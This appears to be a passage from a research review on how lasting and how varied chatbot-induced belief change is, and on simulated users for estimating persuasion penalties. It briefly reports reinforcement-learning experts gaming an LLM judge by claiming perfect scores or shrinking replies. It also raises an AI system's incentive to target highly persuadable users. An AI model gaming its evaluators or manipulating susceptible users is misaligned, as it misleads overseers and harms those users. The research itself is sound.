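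If a penalty counts the gap from baseline for as long as it lasts, the slow end of the curve can add more to the penalty than the beginning. Suppose a conversation moves someone by 10 points. Over ten months, the gap adds up to about 11 point-months (one point-month is a gap of one point for one month) under the single exponential and about 21 under the curve with a lasting part. Over two years, the totals are about 11 and 41. The two curves match over the first month, so a designer with only a one-month follow-up could underestimate the two-year total by a factor of almost four.

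If only part of a change in opinion lasts, the transition model also needs a separate variable for the temporary part. Suppose two people both support a policy at 60 out of 100. One has done so for years, and the other was at 50 until a conversation yesterday. The second person will probably drift back to about 51, while the first will stay at 60. A model that tracks only current opinion has to predict the same future for both. A single survey can't show how much of each person's opinion is temporary.

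### Repeated conversations

People who use a chatbot tend to use it again, but the experiments above mostly measured the effect of a single conversation on each issue. Participants in the 2026 study could come back for several sessions, but within each experiment every session covered a different issue. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

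The decay curves lead to very different estimates. Suppose someone has one conversation a month about the same issue for a year, each conversation moves them 9 points (about the immediate effect in the 2025 experiment), and the effects simply add up.

| Curve | Total change just after the twelfth conversation | One year after that |
|---|---|---|
| Single exponential | 15 points | 0 points |
| Lasting part plus fading part | 26 points | 15 points |
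| Power law | 29 points | 12 points |

Under the single-exponential model, the total effect levels off after a few months because people forget as much between conversations as they gain from the next one. If part of the effect is permanent, each conversation adds 1.3 points that never fade. Retention of 14%, though small for one conversation, could then lead to a large change over years of use.

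The assumption that effects add up is probably too strong. A chatbot that repeats its arguments isn't giving people new evidence, and someone who already agrees has less left to change. Each conversation might only restore what had faded since the last one, in which case the total effect would stay close to 9 points for as long as the conversations continued, but never exceed 9. People might also get tired of the subject or start to distrust the chatbot, and later conversations could then have no effect or reverse the effect of earlier ones.

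The closest evidence comes from the social media experiment by Allcott and colleagues. There too, the effect faded more slowly as time went on, partly because, in their model, using social media less in one period weakens the habit that drives use in the next. Conversations could work similarly if a changed opinion affects what people later read or ask the chatbot about. The change would then partly sustain itself, and measuring one conversation's effect on one survey answer would not show how.

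A suitable experiment would randomly assign people to have no conversations, one, or many with a chatbot about the same issue, and keep surveying them for months afterward. Some groups would need to hear new arguments each time and others the same ones, since a Bayesian would respond only to the new ones. Researchers would also need to record what people read and discussed between conversations, to tell whether a lasting effect came from the chatbot's arguments or from habits people picked up because of them.

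## How much people differ in their response

If a system moves its users by three points on average, it may have moved nearly everyone by about three, or it may have moved most people very little and a few people a lot. A transition model fitted to averages would be the same in both cases. Suppose 95% of users move by 1 point on a 100-point scale and 5% move by 40. The average change is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 40 = 2.95 points, although most users move by only about a third of that.

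A designer who considers one 40-point change worse than forty 1-point changes might square each change before penalising it. For the average user, the squared change is 2.95², or about 8.7. Averaged over the actual users, it is 0.95 × 1² + 0.05 × 40², or about 81, so a penalty computed on the average user misses 89% of it. The difference is the variance of the individual changes:

mean of the squares = square of the mean + variance

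This can make the worse policy look better. A policy that moves every user by 3 points has a squared change of 9. If we calculate the squared change for the average user, this policy looks slightly worse than the one with the 5% tail (9 against 8.7). If we instead calculate it for each user and take the average, the first policy's squared change is one-ninth as large.

Without squaring, the average gives the right total in this example because everyone moves in the same direction. If half the users moved up by 10 points and half moved down by 10, the average change would be zero, and so would a penalty based on it.

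### What a trial can show about individuals

A standard trial puts each person in only one condition, so identical results in the two groups could mean that the system changed nobody or that it changed everybody. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone supports a policy, even unlimited data can't establish the share of people affected negatively, except when the outcome in one condition is certain in advance.

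The data give a range for how much people differ in their response, and asking people questions beforehand can narrow it. Suppose half of a population supports a policy before an experiment and half opposes it. Afterwards, 50% of the control group supports it, and 60% of the people who talked to a chatbot do.

| People | Support without the chatbot | Support with the chatbot | Share the chatbot may have turned against the policy |
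|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, ignoring earlier answers | 50% | 60% | 0 to 40% |
| Earlier supporters | 90% | 95% | 0 to 5% |
| Earlier opponents | 10% | 25% | 0 to 10% |

The last two rows together show that the chatbot turned at most 7.5% of people against the policy; from the first row alone, the limit would be 40%. Counting changes in both directions, the chatbot changed the answers of between 10% and 25% of people. That range would be 10% to 90% if the researchers had not asked people beforehand.

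*Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) gives the tightest possible ranges for outcomes on a scale, such as ratings from 0 to 100. According to *Bounds on Distributional Treatment Effect Parameters using Panel Data* (2020), repeated observations of the same people can narrow the ranges much further if additional assumptions hold. A common shortcut is to assume that everyone would have the same rank in both conditions, so that the person with the median opinion after using the system would also have had the median opinion without it. Nothing in the data supports this assumption, which would imply that the system affected nobody whenever the two groups had identical results.

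A trial can also estimate the average effect within a subgroup, such as people over 60, but this average can also fail to reveal a small number of people who move a lot. If the 5% of users who move by 40 points are spread evenly across the subgroups, every subgroup will have an average of 2.95 points. Kallus notes that the worst-affected 5% of people must do at least as badly as the 5% in the subgroups with the worst averages. Subgroup averages don't limit how much worse the worst-affected people can do.

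A small average effect can also have more than one explanation. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) gives the example of a school curriculum that could change students' political attitudes. If few students change their attitudes, there may have been few left to persuade, or the curriculum may have persuaded only a small share of those who were open to it. A curriculum designer who wants to forecast the effect on a different population needs to know which explanation is correct.

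### Separating real variation from noise

If a system had exactly the same effect on everyone, it would shift all their answers without changing how spread out they are. *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* uses this logic to look for signs that antidepressants work better for some patients than for others. A larger spread in the treated group would suggest that they do.

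People can respond differently to a treatment even when answers in the treated group are no more spread out than in the control group. For example, a chatbot that pulls everyone towards the same position moves the people furthest from it the most, which brings their answers closer together. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* compared the variances of the treated and control groups in 208 medical trials and found a significant difference in 19% of them. On average, the variance was 11% smaller in the treated group.

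Researchers can learn more from the spread of the changes between two measurements. In the control group, these changes come from noise and ordinary drift. *Within-individual design for assessing true individual responses in resistance training-induced muscle hypertrophy* describes how to subtract them:

SD of individual effects = √(SD² of changes in treated group − SD² of changes in control group)

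SD is the standard deviation. Suppose it is 5 points in the control group. In the example with the 5% tail, it would then be about 9.9 in the treated group, and the formula gives the correct value, 8.5. A squared penalty uses the average squared change, which is the square of the average effect plus the square of this value. Here that is 2.95² + 8.5², or about 81. A designer can therefore estimate it for a policy without knowing which users changed.

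The method assumes that noise is the same in both groups and that the system's effects are unrelated to how people would have changed anyway. *An appraisal of the SDIR as an estimate of true individual differences* warns that noise may differ between groups in exercise trials, partly because participants know which group they are in and don't all stick to the programme. Chatbot experiments probably have similar problems, because participants know whether a chatbot has argued with them and some talk to it for longer than others.

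Even a correct standard deviation doesn't show whether a few people moved much more than the rest. If individual effects followed a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, almost nobody would move by 40 points, and more than a third of people would move in the opposite direction from the average.

Some medical researchers try to measure individual effects by counting "responders", the patients who improve by more than some threshold. Liu, Senn and Howard criticize this practice in Alzheimer's trials in *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments*, and defend their criticism in *Response to letter to the editor* (2025). Their objection applies equally to persuasion. Suppose a chatbot moves everyone by exactly 2 points, noise has a standard deviation of 8, and anyone who moves by more than 10 points counts as a responder. About 11% of the control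 group and 16% of the treated group will qualify. The chatbot affects everyone equally, but the difference between the groups could be misread as showing that it strongly affects 5% of people and has no effect on the rest.

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a trial with 400 people, bases its threshold on measurement noise. With the usual 95% cut-off, the formula is

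threshold = 1.96 × √2 × SD × √(1 − reliability)

The humility scores had a standard deviation of 0.763 and a reliability of 0.864, so a person's score had to move by about 0.78 points to count as a change. The average effect was only 0.187. More people crossed this threshold after the AI dialogue than in the control group, but that would also happen if the dialogue had shifted everyone equally. Participants' rank order is better evidence that their responses differed, because it changed more after the dialogue than in the control condition, and an equal shift would not change it.

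### Estimating one person's response

The direct way to measure an individual effect is to repeat the experiment on the same person. *Avoiding causal fraud* recommends giving each patient both the treatment and the placebo in a random order. This is harder with persuasion, because an argument heard in one round may still affect the person in the next. Researchers can instead have the chatbot argue about some issues and stay neutral on others with the same person. This measures how persuadable the person is in general.

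Such estimates are noisy. If the change in a single rating has a noise of 20 points, an experiment with eight issues of each kind estimates the person's average response with a standard error of 10 points. Hierarchical models reduce this error by combining each person's result with everyone else's:

estimate = m + τ²/(τ² + s²) × (x − m)

Here x is the person's own result, s is its standard error, m is the average effect in the population and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects. The noisier someone's result, the more the model pulls it towards the average.

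Hackenburg and colleagues used this approach to check whether any human persuader could beat their AI models. None of the 318 estimates did. When the estimates were not pulled towards the average, three were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone would produce about 16 if all the humans were exactly as persuasive as the AI.

This works well on average but badly for people in the tail. Suppose a user's true change is 40 points and the measured change is also 40, with s = 10. With m = 2.95 and τ = 8.5, the model's estimate is 18.5, because the formula assumes that effects follow a bell curve and so treats a 40-point result as mostly noise. A model with one group at 1 point and another at 40 would give a 99% probability that this user belonged to the second, and would estimate the change at almost 40. The squared penalty would then be more than four times as large, from the same data.

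### Who changes their mind

People can respond differently just because they start with different preferences or beliefs. Under the mere-exposure rule, for example, the same item moves users more the further their preferences are from it. A good transition model would predict such differences without assuming that some people are more susceptible than others. It needs separate parameters for each person only if differences remain after accounting for their starting states.

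In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 British participants discussed a topic such as space exploration with GPT-5, which was randomly assigned an extroverted or introverted personality and a position for or against the topic. People rated the model as more trustworthy and persuasive when it shared their opinion, but changed their opinion more when it disagreed with them. Matching the model's personality to the participant's had no detectable effect on opinion change. A penalty based on how persuasive users find an assistant would therefore have been higher when the model agreed with participants, even though they changed their opinion less.

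However, the experiment had no comparison group that skipped the conversation. As in Teng and colleagues' study of moral judgments, extreme ratings may have moved towards the middle by chance, which would look like persuasion whenever the model disagreed with the participant.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found something closer to the opposite. They asked 1,523 Americans to consider proposals on four political topics. For each topic, they randomised whether participants first had a three-minute conversation with a language model, which side the model favoured, and whether it was instructed to argue for that side. Models instructed to argue changed people's answers, while models without those instructions had no detectable average effect.

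The researchers preregistered six characteristics that might predict whose views would change. Trust in language models, familiarity with them, belief in their neutrality, interest in politics and the variety of news people followed did not significantly predict this after correction for multiple tests. People may still have differed in how they responded.

Party was the exception, as people moved about 6 percentage points less when the model argued against their own party's side. The researchers had predicted no difference, and the effect in their pilot was in the opposite direction. The result was statistically significant only when they combined conversations with and without instructions to argue, and they say it needs replication.

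The two experiments may be compatible, because Eder and colleagues measured opinions on a scale, whereas Aldahoul and colleagues asked people to support or oppose a proposal. Someone firmly opposed can move considerably on a scale and still answer "oppose". In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI outperformed human persuaders by a larger margin among people who initially disagreed more or knew less about the issue.

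### Extreme partisans a week later

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to a chatbot that plays a typical member of the other party makes people like that party more. In one study, 500 Democrats and Republicans talked to such a chatbot about environmental policy. Beforehand, Democrats badly underestimated how much Republicans care about the environment, while Republicans were nearly right about Democrats. Democrats' beliefs became much more accurate, and Republicans' only slightly more. The obvious explanation is that Democrats had more to learn because their starting beliefs were less accurate, not that the two groups respond differently to information.

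Another study randomly assigned 1,104 Democrats to five minutes with a chatbot playing a Republican or with one that debated cats versus dogs. Immediately afterwards, the first group rated Republicans 9.75 points more warmly than the second on a 100-point scale (0.46 standard deviations). A week later, among the 84% of participants who answered again, the difference was 1.03 points (0.05 standard deviations) and no longer statistically significant. Because many people had given ratings near zero, the researchers also compared ranks. By that measure, about 21% of the effect remained, and this was significant.

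The remaining effect seemed to be concentrated among the most extreme partisans. It was significant in that group, but the registered test of whether the group differed from everyone else was not (p = 0.11). In an exploratory analysis that added follow-up data from an earlier experiment, the researchers found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations in the more extreme half of participants and 0.12 overall. If the pattern is real, a model fitted to the average would underestimate the lasting change in the people with the strongest views.

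### Traits and circumstances

Findings about personality are correlational, because researchers can't randomly assign users' personalities. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had language models try to change students' answers to questions about science, logic and probability. Afterwards, the students filled in a questionnaire designed to measure susceptibility to persuasion. The model's success rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for each additional standard deviation in a student's score. Most of the link came from students who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Students who rated themselves as more expert gave more accurate initial answers but were no harder to persuade.

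Circumstances made a bigger difference. In one experiment, the model argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, then tried to talk students out of a correct answer they had been confident about. It succeeded 48% of the time when nobody had told them its earlier advice was wrong, and 21% when they had received this feedback. The researchers assigned the feedback at random, so the feedback caused the difference.

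A person's susceptibility can also change. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a 15-minute exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training, and found that it made AI persuasion less effective. A transition model that gives each user a fixed level of susceptibility would miss changes like this.

Responses also depend on the system and the setting. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between language models and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, the models and humans were almost equally persuasive (a difference of 0.02 standard deviations), but sampling error left about 76% of the variation between results unexplained. Each result is an average over many people, so this variation in the AI's advantage over humans doesn't measure how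 much individuals differ.

Together, the type of language model, the topic and whether there was a real conversation seemed to explain 82% of the variation between studies, although none was significant alone. Hölbling and colleagues warn that this statistical model may be overfitted. It uses five predictors for only 12 results, and it implies that GPT-3 models are more persuasive, relative to humans, than GPT-4 models are, which is hard to believe.

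### Heavy users, young people and people with mental illness

People choose how much to use an AI system, so heavy users may differ from light users in ways the system did not cause. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, for example, and comparing them with light users could then make it look as if the chatbot had made them lonely. To separate the system's effects from these other differences, researchers have to randomly assign people to use it more or less.

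In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied 992 people who asked a language model for relationship advice every day for five days. They randomly assigned whether the model used personal information about each person. How close people felt to the AI and how competent they thought it was depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. The personalisation finding is experimental, but the finding about repeated use is only a before-and-after comparison, because everyone used a model for all five days. A five-day study is also weak evidence about people who have used a chatbot heavily for years.

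Jones and colleagues provide limited evidence on age. Their first three experiments used students with an average age of about 21, and the fourth used adults with an average age of 37. Both groups relied less on a model after learning that it had made mistakes, but they differed in more than age, and neither shows how children would respond. Neither the questionnaire nor the six characteristics that Aldahoul and colleagues tested cover mental illness, so these results can't show whether people with a mental illness are more susceptible.

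An experiment on a general sample can easily miss a large effect on a small group. Suppose 1% of people would move by 40 points and nobody else would move at all. An experiment with 1,000 participants would include about ten of these people, five in each condition. The average effect would be 0.4 points, which is too small to detect reliably because the standard error would be about 1.3 points if ratings had a standard deviation of 20. To study such people, researchers would have to know who they are and recruit them deliberately. An AI system that talks to the same users every day could identify them from their responses, and if it earned more reward by changing them, it would have an incentive to target them.

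## How language models are built to stand in for users

Developers can use simulated users in experiments that would be too slow or too harmful to run on people. They make a simulated user by giving a language model a description of the person to imitate, training it on what people have written, or both. Most of these methods aim to reproduce what someone would say today, but penalizing an AI for changing a user's preferences or beliefs also requires predicting how that user would change.

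### Prompts with traits, interviews and past answers

The simplest method is to prompt the model with a few demographic traits. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026), the prompt gives a person's age, gender, politics, religion, education and income, and instructs the model to respond as that person. It can also include the person's answers to earlier questions. Prompts that give only traits encourage stereotyped answers, and *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated survey respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups.

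Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, measured how much a fuller description helps. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants also completed surveys, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated these measures. In the current version of the paper, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 one kind of information about each person and asked it to answer as that person would, without showing it the answers it had to predict. The table shows how often its predictions matched people's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

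| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic traits were barely more useful than assuming that everyone gives the most common answer. Using the interview and survey together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that assumption and how consistently people matched their own answers. A smaller model trained on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions did slightly better (75.2%).

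These figures show that a simulated user can start with roughly the right opinions. The psychology experiments are more relevant to induced change, because they measure how people respond to a treatment. Participants simulated from demographic traits alone exaggerated the treatment effects, and adding the interviews and surveys removed about 46% of the exaggeration. In the economic games, the extra information did not make predictions more accurate.

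Researchers call a simulated user built from one real person's data a digital twin. Many use the *Twin-2K-500* dataset, for which Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over four waves. Later work differs mainly in which data it uses and how it presents them to the model. *InterviewSim* (2026) uses public interviews, and *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) compares a raw record of someone's answers with a written profile. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) first identifies which traits a new question depends on, then searches the person's other answers for evidence about those traits.

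A digital twin can have a low average error without capturing much about the individual. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), models that estimated people's personalities from their writing often stayed close to the population average. Even an accurate twin usually has no examples of its subject changing their mind, so the language model has to infer how that person would do so from what it has learned about people in general.

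### Training on what people write

Chatbots simulate users poorly, partly because their developers trained them to be helpful. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *ODYSSIM* that this training makes simulated people too agreeable and too alike, which would be a serious fault in a model of persuasion.

They therefore started with a model that had not yet had this training, and trained it on the human side of 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets. These include chatbot conversations, Reddit threads and psychology experiments. Many records lacked a description of the speaker, so a language model wrote one using only the first 60% of the conversation to avoid giving away the ending. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate expert for each of 23 tasks, such as role-play and predicting survey answers. Finally, they trained one model on the experts' best outputs.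 With only 8 billion parameters, it scored an average of 64.6 across the tasks, close to the 65.5 of Claude Opus 4.7.

In a test outside its training data, the model played customers in 165 conversations with a shop's or airline's AI agent. Its reactions to the agent matched real people's almost as well as people's reactions matched each other (93.2 against 93.5 out of 100). This is good evidence that the model can play a customer, but the test did not measure whether anyone's beliefs or preferences changed, and a customer who wants a refund usually wants it throughout the conversation.

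Reinforcement learning also led the experts to game their scores. In one social task, where a language model judged the dialogue, an expert wrote lines claiming that the relationship deserved a perfect score. In another, replies shrank to phrases like "I'm fine", which gave the judge fewer mistakes to count. Zhou and colleagues reduced both problems with a detector and different scoring rules.

### Training to pass for a real user

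A person could reasonably reply to the same message in many ways, so matching the exact reply they gave may be the wrong goal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, instead reward a model for replies that a judge can't tell from the user's own. The judge, a larger language model, sees the user's history, the real reply and the simulated one. It gives a score s from 1, if the real reply seems more likely to be human, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

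r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A score of 4, meaning the judge can't tell, earns 0.5, and any score of 5 or more earns 0.67. Without this cap, early versions learned to seem more human than the real users.

The researchers then showed people a user's history with the real and simulated replies. People picked the simulated reply as the real one 57% of the time for chatbot conversations and 50% of the time for Reddit comments. But in one version of the chatbot test, the simulated replies scored about 5 out of 100 for similarity to what the user had written. Some difference is inevitable, but the low score shows that a reply can pass as someone's own without being an accurate prediction of what they would say. Wang and colleagues also leave open whether the model's reasoning resembles human reasoning.

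Language-model judges can be a poor guide to realism over a whole conversation. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, counted a conversation as natural if at least one of three detectors rated it as probably human. Simulators trained with a language-model judge passed 14% or 25% of the time, depending on how the judge scored them, compared with 42% for a simulator trained with no reward for naturalness.

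Their best simulator passed 72% of the time. They trained it against a small detector, which they retrained every 25 steps to keep the simulator from relying on one way of fooling it. Even so, a detector trained specifically to recognise the finished simulator gave the simulator's conversations an average 9% probability of being real, compared with 96% for real conversations.

### Keeping track of a changing state

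In all of these methods, changes in a simulated user's beliefs are implicit in the text it produces. Some simulators also keep a written record of the user's state. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) has a language model revise this record after every exchange. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) includes a rule in the prompt that beliefs and values change slowly and only with "genuine justification". This rule is effectively the transition model, and the language model interprets it in each case.

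*Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) uses firmer rules. A classifier labels each message to the simulated user as an attempt to influence, a request for information or a social remark. Only attempts to influence can change the user's beliefs, desires or intentions. A language model proposes the change, and fixed rules, based partly on the elaboration likelihood model, limit it. These rules are easy to inspect, but they exclude some kinds of influence. A chatbot that changed someone's views through leading questions or months of friendly talk could appear to have had no effect.

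### Beliefs during a conversation

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) measured how people's beliefs change during a conversation, then built a simulator. They analysed 255 conversations between people and GPT-5, usually with four messages from each side. Each person rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after every message from GPT-5 and at the end. GPT-5 argued for the claim if the person started at 50 or below and against it otherwise, and was allowed to lie. Nine people in a control group discussed something unrelated.

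The most detailed results come from 84 people who discussed whether social media are making people stupid. A clustering program divided them into two groups. The 44 people in one group barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position on average. The 40 in the other shifted a lot early on and then moved partway back, ending about 44 points closer on average. The overall average of 23 points describes neither group well.

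The program was set to find two groups, though, so the result doesn't show that there are two kinds of people. Moore and colleagues say that the groups differ mainly in how far people moved. People who agreed more strongly at the start were also more likely to be in the group that moved, perhaps because GPT-5 was arguing against them and their agreement had more room to drop. Asking people about their beliefs so often may also have affected their answers.

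### From message to belief to reply

The simulator from Moore and colleagues stores its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of linked claims in which the probability of one depends on others. For each of 27 debate claims, a language model proposed four related beliefs and the links between them. For the claim about social media, one related belief is that constant use of feeds shortens attention spans. A second language model estimated the probability that a random American adult holds each combination of beliefs, and the researchers calculated the network's probabilities from these estimates.

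A language model splits each message into at most five arguments. It estimates which beliefs each argument concerns, how relevant it is to those beliefs (r), and how strongly it supports the persuader's goal (p, from 0 to 1). It also rates the argument's use of logic, emotion and authority. Each simulated person is susceptible to only one of these, and the ratings determine the argument's force, φ.

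The simulator then updates the network. For an argument in favour of a belief that helps the persuader, the rule is

new odds = old odds × (1 + f × u), with f = (φ/3) × r and u = 2(p − 0.5)

Suppose φ = 0.9, r = 0.8 and p = 0.95. Then f = 0.24 and u = 0.9, so the odds rise by a factor of about 1.22, and a belief at 0.50 rises to 0.55. If the claim under debate has a probability of 0.66 when this belief is true and 0.34 when it is false, agreement with the claim rises from 0.50 to about 0.52. An argument against the persuader's goal divides the odds by the factor instead. Finally, a language model writes a reply based on the new beliefs, the conversation so far and the arguments it found.

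Because the rule is explicit, anyone can check what it implies. It has no term that pulls beliefs back, so it could reproduce the partial return seen in the second group of people only if the simulator treated some of the persuader's arguments as helping the other side. The rule also doesn't discount repetition, so making the same argument twice moves the simulated person twice. After the conversation, the simulated beliefs stay where they are, whereas most of the effect of persuasive conversations on people's political opinions fades within months.

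Another weakness is that the links between beliefs come from a language model's estimate of which beliefs go together across a population. People who think feeds shorten attention spans may also tend to think social media makes people stupid, but persuading someone of the first wouldn't necessarily persuade them of the second.

### Tests of the belief model

Moore and colleagues compared their simulator with a plain language model playing the same part and with another that was given the related beliefs in its prompt but no updating rule.

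| Test | Bayesian network | Plain model | Model shown the beliefs | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness (0 to 100) | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
| Replay error | 0.1429 | 0.1454 | 0.1450 | 0.1507 |
| Gap between arguing for and against | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 | not tested |
| Extra movement when the persuader only repeats the claim | −0.069 | 0.076 | 0.098 | not tested |

GPT-5.4 assigned the likeness scores after reading 50 conversations of each kind along with the belief ratings. The simulator scored about the same as people, but nobody checked whether human judges would agree. Given what Gul and colleagues found about language-model judges, the scores are weak evidence of realism, although the simulator's lead of about 17 points over the other simulators is large.

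Replay error is closer to what a penalty needs. The researchers gave each simulator a participant's initial beliefs, ran the conversation, and compared the final beliefs with those of another person who had started with similar ones. Replay error is the average of the errors in the final belief about the claim, the final related beliefs and the changes in those beliefs. The simulators' replay errors differed by at most 0.0025, or a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. Moore and colleagues call the result a pilot signal.

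All three simulators had lower errors than the human comparison, which used one person's outcome to predict another's. The measure favours guesses near the middle, so lower errors don't make the simulators more human than people. If people's final beliefs were spread evenly from 0 to 1, guessing 0.5 for everyone would give an average error of 0.25, while guessing the belief of another person chosen at random would give 0.33. A simulator could do well on this test and still miss the difference between people whose beliefs barely change and people whose beliefs change a lot.

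The plain language models behaved oddly in the other tests. In one pair of conversations, the model shown the related beliefs moved by 0.92 when the persuader argued that felons should regain the vote, and not at all when the persuader argued the opposite. Both language models also moved more when the persuader just repeated that the claim was true (or false) than when GPT-5 argued properly. The Bayesian network moved less, which seems more realistic, but this is largely because of a rule that gives little weight to messages without an argument.

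The choice of simulator also changed which persuader looked strongest. Moore and colleagues ranked five language models alongside the persuader that only repeated the claim. Repetition ranked second of six when the simulator was the plain model, first when it was the model shown the related beliefs, and last when it was the Bayesian network. There was no human ranking for comparison, but repetition is unlikely to beat nearly every leading language model. A designer who used the plain model to calculate penalties could penalise harmless repetition more heavily than skilled persuasion.

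### Producing the two futures

A simulated user can supply both futures because a designer can restart the program from the same state repeatedly. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe such models as explicitly counterfactual because they predict what would happen if a system took a given action.

Suppose a simulated user starts with a confidence of 0.50 in some claim. Its final confidence averages 0.62 over 100 runs with the system and 0.53 over 100 runs with the comparison policy, so the induced change is 0.09. Many runs are necessary because a language model's output is partly random. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the difference is about 0.02. The designer can copy the simulated user partway through and question the copy without affecting the conversation, which is impossible with a person.

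To simulate a person's future without the system, a designer has to include the other influences on their beliefs, such as reading the news and talking to friends. The network from Moore and colleagues changes only when a persuader sends a message, so its baseline without the system would just be its starting beliefs. *HorizonBench* simulates other influences in a simple way, with invented life events.

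Realistic conversation also doesn't guarantee that the difference between the futures is right. Someone whose view has moved 20 points and someone who is only being polite might both reply, "That's a fair point." Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, is sceptical of the broader argument that language models can replace people in research because they have passed the Turing test.

A simulated user could mislead a designer even if its changes in belief look realistic. For example, it might always lower its agreement by 4 or 44 points, chosen at random, and write fluent replies to match. Many of its conversations would look like those of the 84 people who discussed social media, and a judge might find nothing wrong with them. But its beliefs would change by the same amount on average whatever the system said, so the predicted induced change would be zero for every policy. To detect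 this, researchers would have to randomly assign different messages to both people and simulated users, then check whether the messages that change people more also change the simulated users more.

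## How well simulated people predict human belief change

Researchers judge simulated people by at least four standards: how well they reproduce a population's opinions, the average effect of a message, the spread of changes across people, and one person's change over time. A simulator can meet one of these standards and fail the next. Suppose a message moves half the people in a group up 10 points on an opinion scale and doesn't change the rest. A simulator that gives everyone the right starting opinion and never changes it misses the effect. One that moves everyone up 5 points gets the average effect right but the spread wrong. One that moves the wrong half up 10 points gets both the average and the spread right but is wrong about every person's change.

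### A population's opinions

Simulated people often fail even the first standard. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports that surveys of digital twins estimate American public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults, and that the twins made some answers look nearly universal. These errors matter for predicting belief change because a message's effect usually depends on what people already think.

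Language models may do better when they estimate a population's opinions directly than when they simulate individuals. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes an attempt to reproduce a survey of 996 Americans with a language model. When the model answered as individuals with given demographic traits, the error in the distribution of answers was three times as large as when researchers asked it for the overall result.

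### The average effect of a message

The best-known evidence on average effects is a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They used GPT-4 to simulate how such samples would answer in each condition, and took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, at least as high as the correlation for human forecasters.

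The version published in 2026, with a slightly different set of effects, confirms the strong correlation but reports that the predictions were systematically too large. This would be easy to fix if every effect were too large by the same factor. For example, if a simulator doubled every effect, it would double every penalty, and a designer could compensate by halving λ. But the designer would need results from some experiments on people to find the factor, and it might differ between kinds of message.

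A high correlation across very different experiments also doesn't show that a simulator can rank similar versions of one chatbot. A megastudy, which compares many treatments for the same outcome, is a closer test. In 15 megastudies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of expert forecasters.

Other tests had similar results. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used language models to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments. The predictions were 78% accurate overall, but less accurate on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. According to *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, in which a treatment's effect depends on something else, such as the person's age or what else they have read. A designer needs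 to predict interactions to know which users a message will affect most.

Training on experimental data may help. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) built a dataset of 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. In studies left out of training, the paper's best model matched the distribution of people's responses 36% better than the model it was trained from. This makes the simulated answers more realistic, but it may not make the predicted effects more accurate.

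### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

Suppose people who don't see a message average 50 on a belief scale and people who do average 53. A simulator that predicts 50 for both groups is off by only 1.5 points on average but misses the whole 3-point effect. A simulator that predicts 60 and 63 is off by 10 points but gets the effect right, because the error is the same in both groups and cancels out.

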